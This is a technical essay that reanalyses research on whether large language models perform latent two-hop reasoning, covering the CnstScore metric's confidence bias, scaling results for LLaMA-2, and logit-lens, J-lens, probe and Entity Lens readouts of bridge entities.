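But copying can lower the score even when the model's own answer agrees with the text. If the text contained "Mary" and the model copied it with a probability of 0.99, CnstScore would be about −0.877, well below −0.611. The only difference is that the model is more confident when it copies. Part of the gap between the second and third rows may therefore come from confidence, and we can't tell from the averages how much comes from a difference in knowledge instead.

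The gap between the first two rows is easier to explain. Adding a sentence that names Stevie Wonder as the singer makes the model's output more like its output for the one-hop prompt. If the 7B model could already reliably identify him from the song and use that, the extra sentence would presumably help less. Some of the improvement could again come from association, because the extra sentence puts the words "Stevie Wonder" into the prompt. One could measure this by naming him in a sentence that doesn't identify him as the singer, such as "Stevie Wonder was born in Michigan", and seeing how much of the improvement remains.

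### Cross-entropy rewards confidence

In the two-token example, identical outputs score −0.611, but different outputs can score higher. This is possible because the team uses cross-entropy instead of the more usual measures of how far apart two distributions are, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The *entropy* of a distribution measures how spread out it is. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. Cross-entropy, entropy and KL divergence are related by a simple equation:

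cross-entropy of P and Q = entropy of P + KL divergence of P from Q

The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Yang and colleagues reject it because it contains "an entropy term that is irrelevant to consistency" and that can dominate the score. KL does have an entropy term, since it equals cross-entropy minus entropy, but the subtraction removes entropy that the cross-entropy already includes. Cross-entropy is the measure that mixes similarity with entropy, so their argument favours KL.

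Splitting CnstScore into its parts shows the consequence:

CnstScore = −(average entropy of the two outputs) − (average KL divergence in the two directions)

The score can therefore rise when the two-hop output becomes more like the one-hop output or more concentrated on a few tokens. The table below shows both effects for a one-hop output of (0.7, 0.3). The calculation is an illustration and does not come from the team's paper.

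| Two-hop output | Average entropy | Average KL divergence | CnstScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.642 | 0.022 | −0.664 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.556 | 0.027 | −0.583 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.468 | 0.135 | −0.603 |

The identical output, (0.7, 0.3), scores worse than (0.8, 0.2) and slightly worse than (0.9, 0.1). The score is highest at about (0.82, 0.18). Outputs more confident than about (0.91, 0.09) score worse than the identical output, which is why copying with a probability of 0.99 did badly.

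This problem comes from averaging the two directions. The team averages them to make the score symmetric and hopes this will also make it less sensitive to entropy. In the gradient test, however, averaging adds a sensitivity that one of the directions alone would not have. The one-hop output doesn't change during the test, so H(p2H, p1H), which uses that output as the weights, is smallest when the two outputs are identical. The other direction, H(p1H, p2H), is smallest when the two-hop output puts all its probability on the one-hop prompt's most likely token.

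This doesn't measure consistency. In the example, a model that gives "Mary" 0.8 when it has only the song title is more confident in that name than it is when the prompt names Stevie Wonder. The score may still measure something sensible, since a model that uses its information about Stevie Wonder should arguably favour its best guess at his mother's name.

### What a KL version would change

The gradient test uses only the sign of the change, so many prompts would get the same result with KL as with CnstScore. The results would differ when similarity and confidence move in opposite directions and the change in confidence is larger. If a push moves the two-hop output from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), the test finds evidence for the second hop with CnstScore and against it with KL. Conversely, a push from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.75, 0.25) brings the outputs closer together but lowers CnstScore from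 −0.583 to −0.593.

The test works worst on prompts where the two outputs already match. The KL divergence is then at its minimum, so a very small push in either direction barely changes it, and the sign of CnstScore's slope depends entirely on whether the push makes the output more or less concentrated. The test therefore measures confidence on the prompts where the model may have made both hops successfully. KL alone wouldn't detect the second hop on these prompts either, because its slope would be zero, but it wouldn't produce a misleading sign.

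Perfect matches are probably rare in the 7B model, given how much its score improved when the text named the singer. It is unknown how often confidence decides the sign in less extreme cases, or whether 0.64 is too high or too low. It is too high if pushing towards a name usually makes the model's answer more concentrated, and too low if it usually spreads the answer out. Anyone who repeats the experiment could settle this with little extra work by recording the change in entropy and the change in KL separately for each prompt.

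The Jensen–Shannon divergence would also be a reasonable choice. It compares each output with the average of the two, so it is symmetric, and like KL it is 0 only when the outputs are identical. It can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.693), whereas KL has no upper limit, so a single token that one prompt makes likely and the other makes almost impossible can dominate the KL value.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the log probability of the correct answer in place of CnstScore and reached the same conclusion about model size. This is some evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on the details of CnstScore. But the log probability also tends to rise when the model becomes more confident in an answer that is already right, so this version doesn't remove the effect of confidence. It also brings back the problem of false information that CnstScore was meant to avoid.

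Entropy is a bigger problem when researchers compare raw scores across prompts or models. Two identical outputs of (0.7, 0.3) score −0.611. A one-hop output of (0.99, 0.01) and a two-hop output of (0.9, 0.1) score higher, at about −0.298, even though they differ, because both are more concentrated. With KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, identical outputs would score 0 on every prompt.

Wang and colleagues treat CnstScore as a measure of how similar two outputs are, and they compared it before and after quantization. In Llama3-8B, the quantized versions had lower CnstScore than the original in the early layers and much higher CnstScore in the deeper ones. If quantization also changes how concentrated the model's outputs are, some of that difference may be unrelated to how the model uses a bridge entity.

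## How do the two hops change as models grow?

Relative frequencies are safer than raw scores for comparing models, because each one measures how often a score rises within a single model. Yang and colleagues calculated them for LLaMA-2 7B, 13B and 70B, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. The first three rows of the table give the highest relative frequency at any layer, with that layer's number in brackets. The last three give the number of fact composition types, out of 52, whose relative frequency peaked above 0.8.

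| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity substitution | 0.71 (31) | 0.72 (39) | 0.78 (79) |
| First hop, relation substitution | 0.63 (20) | 0.64 (36) | 0.76 (75) |
| Second hop | 0.64 (30) | 0.65 (14) | 0.61 (40) |
| Types above 0.8, first hop, entity substitution | 18 | 25 | 34 |
| Types above 0.8, first hop, relation substitution | 21 | 27 | 38 |
| Types above 0.8, second hop | 10 | 7 | 5 |

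Yang and colleagues conclude that the first hop becomes substantially stronger as models grow, while the second stays about the same. After a rough correction for chance, recall under relation substitution rises from 26% of prompts in the 7B model to 52% in the 70B model, and use of the bridge entity falls from 28% to 22%.

Eleven types passed 0.8 on the first hop at every size and with both substitutions. The team names two types that did so on the second hop at every size, "founder of person's undergraduate university" and "president of anthem's country". Neither is convincing, because a push towards "United" may favour famous Americans as founders and the anthem type has only 38 prompts.

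### The peaks fall at different depths

With entity substitution, the first hop peaks in the last layer of all three models, so the rise from 0.71 to 0.78 comes too late to help with the second hop. The relation substitution peaks are more informative because all three come before the last layer, and they also rise more as the models grow.

The second hop's peak moves the other way, from the second-to-last layer in the 7B model to the middle of the 70B model. A push at layer 30 of the 7B model can affect the answer through only one later layer, while a push at layer 40 of the 70B model can do so through 39. The 70B model's 0.61 may therefore be better evidence of a second hop than the 7B model's 0.64.

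The three peaks may come from different processes, which weakens the claim that the second hop stays the same. Comparing the models at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the layers, would be fairer. The position of a peak can also be misleading if several layers have almost the same frequency, so the move towards the middle is weak evidence until someone compares the whole curves.

### Do both hops succeed on the same prompts?

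A model that reasons in two hops has to make both of them on the same prompt. Yang and colleagues therefore combined the two tests, layer by layer. Each prompt has one of four outcomes:

- both tests succeed, which the team counts as two-hop reasoning
- only the first-hop test succeeds
- only the second-hop test succeeds
- neither succeeds

If each test were a coin toss, both would succeed on 25% of prompts. In the 7B model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts with entity substitution and up to 38% with relation substitution. The team describes this as moderate evidence of two-hop reasoning.

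When tested separately, the two hops succeed on 71% and 64% of prompts. If they were independent, both would succeed on about 45.4% of prompts (0.71 × 0.64), and the observed rate is about 46%. The 25% baseline is too low for judging whether the hops are related, because it assumes that each succeeds only half the time.

The next table gives the same comparison for all three models. The products come from multiplying the published peaks and don't appear in the team's paper.

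| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hops, entity substitution | 0.46 (30) | 0.43 (35) | 0.45 (73) |
| Product of the separate peaks | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Both hops, relation substitution | 0.38 (30) | 0.37 (35) | 0.43 (74) |
| Product of the separate peaks | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The products are only approximate guides, because the two hops usually peak at different layers. At any single layer, the product of the two frequencies can't be higher than the product of the peaks and will often be lower. A joint frequency slightly below the product in the table is therefore not evidence that one hop interferes with the other.

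For the 7B model with entity substitution, the second-hop and joint frequencies both peak at layer 30, which allows a closer check of whether the two hops are related. The first-hop frequency at that layer can't be above 0.71. If it is close to 0.71, the hops are nearly unrelated. If it is 0.68, unrelated hops would occur together on 44% of prompts, so the observed 46% would indicate a weak connection.

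Even a perfect connection between recall and use would not raise the joint frequency by much. Suppose the 7B model actually recalls the bridge entity on 42% of prompts and uses it on 28%, all of them among the 42%, and each test has an independent 50% chance of succeeding when its hop is absent. Both tests would then succeed on about 50% of prompts, compared with 45% if recall and use were unrelated. The joint frequency therefore could not have provided strong evidence for a connection, and the measured 46% provides little.

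Pooling the 52 types could also produce a small excess over the product. If some types are easy on both tests and others hard on both, successes will coincide more often across the whole dataset, even if the hops are unrelated within each type.

The joint count adds almost nothing to what the separate tests already established, but none of this is evidence against either hop. A model may be just as good at using what it knows about Stevie Wonder whether or not it recognises "Superstition". The two successes would then be unrelated, even in a model that often makes both hops.

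The first hop alone also accounts for the whole increase in the only joint result that grows with size. With relation substitution, the joint frequency rises from 0.38 in the 7B model to 0.43 in the 70B model. Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at two-hop reasoning when the relation changes, but the joint frequency would have reached 0.44 if it had followed the product of the two peaks.

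Yang and colleagues also report that at least one hop succeeds on more than 80% of prompts in the 7B model's later layers. Chance alone would give a high rate, since two coin tosses produce at least one success 75% of the time.

### What "more than 80%" means for individual types

The paper's abstract claims strong evidence of two-hop reasoning for some types of prompt, with the model using the two-hop route "in more than 80% of the prompts". The threshold behind this claim is lower, because the team counts a type as strong if both tests succeed on more than 64% of its prompts. The 64% comes from 0.8 × 0.8, so 80% is the success rate each hop would need to reach that threshold if the two were independent.

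With entity substitution, 7 types pass this threshold in the 7B model, 3 in the 13B model and 12 in the 70B model. With relation substitution, the counts are 3, 3 and 9. The 12 types are the team's "up to 23%" of types. Both counts rise only between 13B and 70B, after falling or staying level from 7B to 13B, so they are only weak evidence of a steady trend.

One prompt type passes in every model and with both substitutions. Yang and colleagues call it "anthem of capital's country", but their example prompt asks for the anthem of the country led by president Lazarus Chakwera, which belongs to "anthem of president's country". The second name is probably correct. The president type has 50 prompts, so its frequencies must be multiples of 0.02, and all six published values are (0.68, 0.82 and 0.66 with entity substitution, 0.74, 0.82 and 0.68 with relation substitution). If so, the team's best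 example of two-hop reasoning rests on 50 prompts, and the 70B model does slightly worse on them than the 7B model.

### Could something other than size explain the pattern?

The small number of models is a bigger concern than the number of prompts. The second hop's fall from 0.64 to 0.61 is about 1,400 of the 45,595 prompts, far more than chance variation between prompts would usually produce. But with only three models, the frequencies would come out in rising order one time in six even if size had no effect. The two substitutions also aren't independent confirmations, because they use the same models and the same true mentions.

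Most of the first hop's rise comes between 13B and 70B, partly because that step multiplies the parameters by 5.4, while the step from 7B to 13B less than doubles them. If the frequency rose by the same amount each time the parameters doubled, the 13B model would reach about 0.73 with entity substitution and 0.665 with relation substitution. The actual values are 0.72 and 0.64, so a steady rise fits the entity result well and the relation result less well. The number of types above 0.8 rises more evenly, from 18 to 25 to 34 with entity substitution and from 21 to 27 to 38 with relation substitution.

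Studies of factual knowledge give some independent support for the rise in first-hop recall with model size. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) compared 16 models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and found that factual recall improved steadily with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.79). If a larger model has learned the singers of more songs, it can recall the singer in more prompts. Under entity substitution, the estimated share of prompts with recall rose from 42% in the 7B model to 56% in the 70B model. The share would rise this much if the larger model had learned a third more of the first-hop facts and recalled the facts it had learned at the same rate as the smaller model.

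The evidence on LLaMA-2 itself is less clear. *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested the same three models on 3,070 multiple-choice questions about facts, and they scored about the same, at 57.9%, 57.9% and 58.7%. But picking a fact out of about ten options is easier than producing it, so this test could miss growth in the kind of recall that a two-hop prompt needs. On several other tasks, the 7B and 13B models differed little and the 70B model was clearly better. Their scores on one test of mathematical problem solving, for example, were 28.7%, 30.2% and 48.3%. The late jump in the first hop may therefore reflect a general improvement in the 70B model.

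Three features of the method could also have distorted the comparison.

Each result is the best of a model's 32, 40 or 80 layers, which favors models with more layers because the best of 80 noisy values tends to be higher than the best of 32. For the whole dataset this would add less than 0.001, and the second hop went down in spite of it. It also can't explain the rise with entity substitution, since the last layer is the best one in every model. The effect is larger for types with few prompts. If chance affected each layer separately, a type with 31 prompts and a true frequency of 0.75 at every layer would on average peak at about 0.90 with 32 layers and 0.92 with 80. Sixteen of the 52 types have fewer than 100 prompts, and together they contain only 2% of the prompts, so the counts of types above 0.8 are less reliable than the overall frequencies. Still, a difference of about 0.02 between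 models is unlikely to explain 16 or 17 additional types.

Because both tests ignore the size of a change, they could miss growth in the second hop. If increasing recall had a much larger effect in the 70B model but on the same share of prompts, the relative frequency would not change. Growth could even lower the relative frequency. Suppose that 22% of prompts in the 70B model respond to an increase in recall, and that on another 20% the model already uses the bridge entity so fully that a further increase helps or harms at random. The relative frequency would be 0.61, as observed, but the model would be using the entity on 42% of prompts.

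Lower precision may have affected the 70B results, because the team ran that model in half precision (16 bits per number) and the 7B and 13B models in full precision (normally 32 bits). Rounding can make two nearly equal EntRec values identical, and the first-hop test does not count a tie as a rise. This would lower the 70B result, so rounding is unlikely to explain the increase. For the second hop, rounding could reverse the sign of a slope close to zero or turn it into zero, which does not count as positive. If the true frequency in the 70B model were 0.70, rounding would have to reverse the sign on more than one prompt in five to bring it down to 0.61. That is a lot, but whether it is plausible depends on how many slopes are close to zero, which the team does not report. The team could easily have checked the effect of precision by running the 7B model in half precision as well.

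The increase in first-hop frequencies is therefore probably real for LLaMA-2, though it may mostly reflect larger models knowing more facts. It is less certain that the second hop stayed the same, because its frequency could have stayed flat even if the hop had become stronger.

### What the flat second hop might mean

Yang and colleagues suggest that the result may point to "a fundamental limitation in today's architecture or pretraining" (pretraining is a model's main training on a large body of text). They also suggest that their method may capture only part of the reasoning, in which case it happens more often than they measured.

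The order of a transformer's layers may make the second hop difficult, because each layer can only use what earlier layers have produced. If a model stores the name of Stevie Wonder's mother in layer 10 but does not identify him as the singer until layer 20, it can't use layer 10 to look up her name. It needs a second copy of the fact in a later layer. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measures how many two-hop questions transformers of different sizes can learn. The results fit the hypothesis that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer without written reasoning, but only once if it can write out the steps.

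A larger model has more room to store two copies, though, so if this were the only obstacle, the second hop should improve with size, perhaps slowly. To explain a flat line, we also have to assume that training does little to encourage the second copy.

Some experiments suggest that training limits two-hop reasoning. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models answered single-fact questions almost perfectly but stayed at chance on two-hop questions. Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) barely helped, and larger models did no better. The paper concludes that the failure comes from pretraining, not from a lack of capacity. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports that models perfectly recalled invented facts learned through fine-tuning, but had chance-level accuracy when they had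 to combine them. Both studies measure correct answers, so they can't show that CnstScore failed to rise in LLaMA-2 for the same reason.

The second interpretation is based on Yang and colleagues examining one layer at a time. The end of the prompt may collect information about Stevie Wonder from many layers, and a push at layer 60 comes too late to affect what it collected from layers 40 to 59. This is one reason the team thinks its results might be a lower bound.

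But a lower bound at each size would explain a flat trend only if the method misses more in larger models. This is possible, since the 70B model can spread the computation across its 80 layers. The figures also may not be lower bounds, because word associations can produce a positive slope without any second hop.

Yang and colleagues connect their result to the compositionality gap, the share of questions on which a model knows both facts but fails to combine them. They suggest that a second hop that doesn't improve could explain why the gap did not shrink in GPT-3. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) still cites the LLaMA-2 result as evidence that the second hop is the bottleneck.

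The explanation works only if the first-hop rise comes from knowing more facts. Suppose a model recalls the bridge entity on 60% of the questions for which it knows both facts, and then uses it successfully half the time. It answers 30% of these questions correctly, leaving a gap of 70%. If a larger model recalls the entity on 80% of them and still uses it half the time, it answers 40% correctly, and the gap falls to 60%. Better recall of known facts would therefore shrink the gap even if the second hop didn't change. Knowing more facts wouldn't shrink it, because the gap is measured only on questions where the model knows both facts.

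Yang and colleagues could have separated these possibilities by repeating the first-hop test only on songs whose singer the model can name when asked directly. If the frequency no longer rose with size, their explanation of the gap would be much stronger. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap does shrink with size in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, at least up to a point, so there is less to explain in these newer models.

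## Can the logit lens see an entity that the model has recalled?

Both of Yang and colleagues' tests depend on the logit lens. The first-hop test measures recall with EntRec, which is computed with the lens, and the second-hop test pushes the hidden state along the gradient of EntRec. If a model can represent Stevie Wonder in a form that the lens doesn't show, the first-hop test will miss cases of recall and the second-hop test may push in the wrong direction.

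The logit lens may well miss an entity that the model has recalled, because it shows what the model is about to predict at a given token. After "the singer of 'Superstition'", the next word is probably "is", so the model doesn't have to prepare "Stevie" for output there. It does have to store the singer's identity for use at later tokens, but the form it uses for this may differ from the form that makes it write the name.

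### Two known faults

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* describes two faults of the logit lens. The lens decodes every layer as if it were the last, but a model may represent the same thing differently in different layers (drift). The lens also systematically gives some tokens more probability than the model's final output does (bias).

Bias has little effect on the relative frequencies, because a constant bias towards "Stevie" raises its score after both prompts and mostly cancels out. Drift is a more serious problem. If layer 15 stores Stevie Wonder in a direction that doesn't affect the output matrix's scores, the two scores for "Stevie" will differ only by chance, and the test will not detect recall even if the model always recalls him.

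Yang and colleagues knew about these faults but kept the logit lens because they wanted to study the model's dynamics as they are. That is a reasonable argument against one alternative, the tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer so that its reading matches the model's final output. The correction may show what the model will eventually output instead of what the layer currently represents. Drift is still a problem for the logit lens, though, because a layer can represent an entity in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

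### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a newer readout that corrects for drift without training on the model's answers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), and Anthropic presented it to a wider audience in *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026).

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in a final hidden state changes when each number in an earlier hidden state changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues calculate these slopes on 1,000 prompts and average them:

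J_l = average of ∂x_final,t′ / ∂x_l,t

Here x_l,t is the hidden state of token t after layer l, and x_final,t′ is the last layer's hidden state for token t′, which is either the same token or a later one. The result is one matrix per layer. The J-lens applies it before the usual output step:

J-lens at layer l = softmax(LayerNorm(J_l x_l) · W)

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves x_l unchanged, this is the logit lens.

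Suppose a model's hidden states have only two numbers. A middle layer stores Stevie Wonder in the first, but the output matrix scores "Stevie" by the second. The logit lens uses the same output matrix, so it misses the name at that layer. If the layers above usually copy the first number into the second, J_l will include that copying, and the J-lens will detect the name.

This difference between the lenses is large in a real model. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the directions that the two lenses assign to the same word in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer Google model with about 4 billion parameters. Over 203 words, the cosine between the two directions (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular) averaged 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. So if the J-lens directions are right, the logit lens's directions are almost entirely wrong in the early layers.

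Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens captures much of the same structure as the J-lens, but less reliably, especially in earlier layers. They found the tuned lens less useful than either, because it tended to skip to the answer when a prompt required an unstated intermediate step. Their results stayed qualitatively the same when they calculated J_l only from a hidden state's effects on the current token. The J-lens's advantage may therefore come more from correcting drift than from counting effects on later tokens.

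### Reading Texas at Dallas

Zahedi and colleagues used both lenses on two-hop prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The descriptive mention, "the state containing Dallas", refers to the bridge entity, Texas, and its last token is the city's name. Yang and colleagues measure EntRec at this position. Zahedi and colleagues also used a second set of prompts about the capital of the country containing a city.

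Gemma answered 25 of 46 U.S. prompts and 30 of 51 world prompts correctly, and the study uses only those prompts. Most of the wrong answers named the state or country, such as "Florida" for Tampa and "Switzerland" for Zurich. The table gives the median layer at which the state or country first appeared among a lens's five most likely words at the city token, and the results of several edits.

| | U.S. cities | World cities |
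|---|---|---|
| First readable with the J-lens | Layer 7 | Layer 15 |
| First readable with the logit lens | Layer 22 | Layer 24 |
| Answers redirected by a J-lens swap at the city token | 92% | 98% |
| Answers redirected by a logit-lens swap at the city token | 38% | 25% |
| Answers redirected by a J-lens swap at the last token | At most 8% | At most 22% |

For the U.S. prompts, a state belonging to another city never entered either lens's top five at the city token, so the J-lens shows the right state and does not simply favour state names. But like entity substitution, this control doesn't rule out that the model may associate "Dallas" with "Texas" in any sentence, even one that doesn't ask about a state. Texas appears early, at about a fifth of the model's depth, which fits such an association as well as it fits a first hop. Changing "the state containing Dallas" to "the mayor of Dallas"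 would show how much of the signal depends on the relation, but Zahedi and colleagues report no such test.

The 15-layer difference also doesn't rule out EntRec detecting Texas before layer 22. A word can become much more likely without reaching the top five, and the first-hop test counts any rise. The logit lens may show a faint trace of Texas from early layers, but other effects on the score can easily hide it, so a relative frequency based on it will tend to be closer to 0.5 than the true rate of recall would justify.

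### Swapping Texas for California

To find out whether Gemma uses the state, Zahedi and colleagues replaced it inside the hidden state. With d_old and d_new for the directions that a lens assigns to the two states, each of length 1, the edit is:

new x = x − (x · d_old) d_old + s |x · d_old| d_new

The dot product measures how much Texas the hidden state contains. The edit removes that amount, adds s times as much California, and leaves the rest unchanged. It changed Gemma's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" when applied at the Dallas token with s = 4. The rates in the table come from each set's best layer, which was layer 21 for the U.S. cities and layer 18 for the world cities. The J-lens swap worked about as often as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about a city in the other state, while random edits never worked.

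Swapping the city itself, Dallas for Oakland, redirected only 65% of U.S. answers and 85% of world answers. If Gemma had recalled the capital directly from the city, this swap should have been the more effective one. The result suggests that Gemma uses the state represented at the city token when it processes later tokens.

One objection is that the direction for California might already contain some of the direction for "Sacramento", so that the edit would insert the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Anthropic's Claude models. In one of their prompts, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps made the new answer the top prediction in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They took effect about 17% of the model's depth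 earlier than swaps of the answers. If they had worked by inserting the answer, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

These edits are much stronger evidence of two-hop reasoning than a positive slope of CnstScore, because they change the answer to the one that the new bridge entity requires. If a push only made Californian words more likely, there would be no particular reason to expect the capital as the answer. The edits also suggest that Yang and colleagues' test pushes in a poor direction, since the gradient of EntRec follows the logit lens, and edits along logit-lens directions redirected far fewer answers in Gemma.

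### An entity can be readable where the model doesn't use it

Texas is also readable at the last token of the prompt, "is". For the U.S. prompts, the J-lens shows the state there at an earlier layer than the capital in 92% of cases. The median layer is 23 for the state and 27 for the capital. From these readings alone, someone might conclude that Gemma retrieves Texas at the last token and turns it into Austin there.

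The edits suggest otherwise. To find the layer at which the answer stops depending on the city token, Zahedi and colleagues first copied one hidden state at a time from a prompt about Oakland into the prompt about Dallas. Up to layer 24, copying the city token's hidden state changed the answer, and copying the last token's had no effect. From layer 25 the effects were reversed, so by then the information needed for the answer had moved to the end of the prompt.

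Swapping only the state at the last token almost never produced the new capital, as the bottom row of the table shows. On the Dallas prompt, this swap made Gemma answer "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that Gemma computes the capital from the state at the city token and doesn't use the copy at the last token.

In a separate experiment on single facts, they pushed the last token towards a chosen answer. At the layers where logit-lens directions worked for every item, J-lens directions worked for at most 7%. The failed swap at the last token may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of direction. The swap did change the Dallas answer, though, so the edit wasn't simply too weak to have any effect.

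The world prompts show that readings can mislead in the other direction too. At the last token, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of cases, as one would expect from a memorised link between city and capital. But swapping the country at the city token redirected 98% of the answers, which shows that the country matters even though the readings alone suggest a shortcut.

Gurnee and colleagues also found, on different tasks, that a concept can be readable even when the model's output doesn't depend on it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". After the swap, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" was about equally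 readable in both tasks, but only the choice of author depended on it.

Whichever lens it uses, a recall score such as EntRec can be high at a token whose copy of the entity plays no part in the answer. In Gemma, the logit lens also detects the entity so late that few layers remain in which that token could affect the answer. For U.S. cities, the state typically becomes readable with this lens at layer 22, and the city token stops affecting the answer to the Dallas prompt at layer 25. LLaMA-2 may behave differently, though its first-hop peaks under entity substitution come even later, in the last layer.

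### What the J-lens misses

The J-lens can also fail to show information that a model uses. Zahedi and colleagues tested it on antonyms and on translation from English to French. Using J-lens directions to swap the word in the question changed the answer for at most 7% of pairs, although replacing the word's whole hidden state changed it for 80% to 88%. The hidden state contained the word, but the lens ranked it only about 200th at layer 4. Words with more dictionary senses ranked worse, probably because J_l is an average over many contexts and keeps only a word's consistent effects.

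Country names did much better, ranking first or second at their own token from layer 1. This is encouraging for bridge entities, since most are names, but less so for those whose first token is an ordinary word such as "The" or "United", because the J-lens, like EntRec, reads one token at a time. Zahedi and colleagues used only single-token words and prompts that Gemma answered correctly, so their rates may not hold for more obscure or longer names. Gurnee and colleagues propose J-lens directions for longer phrases but expect that others can improve on them.

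The J-lens may also miss most of a model's information about an entity. Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of each bridge entity by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied it in different ways. The part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation. Swapping this part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. This is good evidence that the lens finds a part of the representation that matters for reasoning, even though it misses most of the representation.

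### Would a trained probe do better?

A *linear probe* might correct for drift by learning the right direction at each layer from examples. Researchers give it hidden states labelled with the correct entity, and it learns which weighted sums of the numbers in each state best predict the label. The logit lens has to use the output matrix, while a probe learns its own weights, so a probe should find anything linear that the lens finds, and probably more.

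*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* tried this on small transformers that its team trained on questions about fictional people, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" Some models composed facts and could answer new combinations, while others had memorised each combined answer separately. The models that composed facts should have to recall Bob's mother to find her boss, so a probe for the mother should work better on them than on the models that memorised answers.

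In a comparison of two models with about 890,000 parameters each, the mother was easier to read from the memorising model, which didn't need her to produce its answer, than from the composing one. The paper reports each probe's loss, which is lower when the probe predicts the entity better and is 6.47 for a probe with no information. A probe reading all the relevant tokens at the third of four layers had a loss of 5.14 on the memorising model and 5.76 on the composing one.

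This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the tables contain only one memorising model, and the composing model of that size had barely learned its task. A second comparison avoids both problems because it uses only the largest model (13.6 million parameters), which composed facts and answered almost perfectly. At the relation token ("mother") in its last layer, the probe's loss was 3.81 for the bridge entity and 3.82 for an arbitrary relation of the first person. The probe could read Bob's other relations as well as it could read who his mother was, so it gave no sign that the model had picked out the mother because the question asked about her.

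How the models handled new questions and how many facts models of a given size could learn clearly separated composing from memorising, but the readability of the bridge entity did not. This finding comes from tiny models trained on artificial text, and it conflicts with *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), which used the logit lens to recover bridge entities from models that composed facts. It still matters for any recall score, because a high score may mean only that the hidden state contains everything the model associates with the first entity.

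For "Superstition", the unselected associations could include the singer, the album and the year. Only relation substitution controls for them, so the flaws in its wording matter more. We would still need this control with a more accurate lens, and might need it even more, because the lens would reveal more of these associations.

### Reading whole names

The Entity Lens addresses a different problem, the reliance on a name's first token. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) take a hidden state from the end of a name and feed it back into the same model as if it were an input token. They follow it with a second vector, trained to make the model write out the name. They train one such vector for each layer and leave the model unchanged.

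With no other text to copy from, the best models reproduced up to 65% of the names in a standard test set exactly. The best model reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences, so the method depends on something models do specifically with names. How often a name occurred in a large collection of training text mattered more to whether models could reproduce it than its number of tokens.

However, Morand and colleagues trained and tested their vectors on names that appear in the text, whereas a two-hop prompt only describes the entity. They give one example closer to a first hop, which isn't enough to show how often the method works on descriptions. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the Entity Lens reads "Paris" from the description of the city and "Eiffel Tower" from the word "landmark".

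The Entity Lens may also complete the recall itself. Suppose a hidden state contains "singer" and "Superstition" but the model hasn't yet connected them. Feeding that state back in gives the model another full set of layers to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder. The name would then come from the second run. The logit lens and the J-lens don't have this problem, because each performs only one fixed calculation on the hidden state.

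### Recalling a name from a description

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) directly tested states that come from descriptions in *Before the Word*. He gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects without their names, each followed by "This object is called". He then compared the hidden state at "called" with the hidden states the model produces for the names, and ranked the right name against ten others. The score is 1 divided by the right name's rank, averaged over the objects. Random ranking would score about 0.27.

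| Model | Depth | Similarity to the name's own state | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 50% | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 75% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 75% | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Phi-3-mini | 50% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Phi-3-mini | 75% | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The logit lens should do well here, because the name is the next word. But halfway through each model it was still near chance, while the similarity measure was already above chance. Removing the directions for the name's first output token and its input embedding barely changed the best similarity scores (in SmolLM2, the score stayed at 0.90 to two decimal places). The similarity therefore comes mostly from information that the logit lens can't detect.

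That information may not be about the exact name, though. Cárdenas Piepereit matched the ten competing names for familiarity and length but not for meaning, so a state that contained only "some kind of kitchen tool" could rank "whisk" above ten unrelated objects. To check for this, he moved the state at "called" into a prompt with no description and measured how much more likely the right name became. Halfway through the models, the state from the object's own description raised the name's log probability no more than the state from a similar object's description. At 75% depth, it raised the log probability by 0.70 to 4.28 more across the three models.

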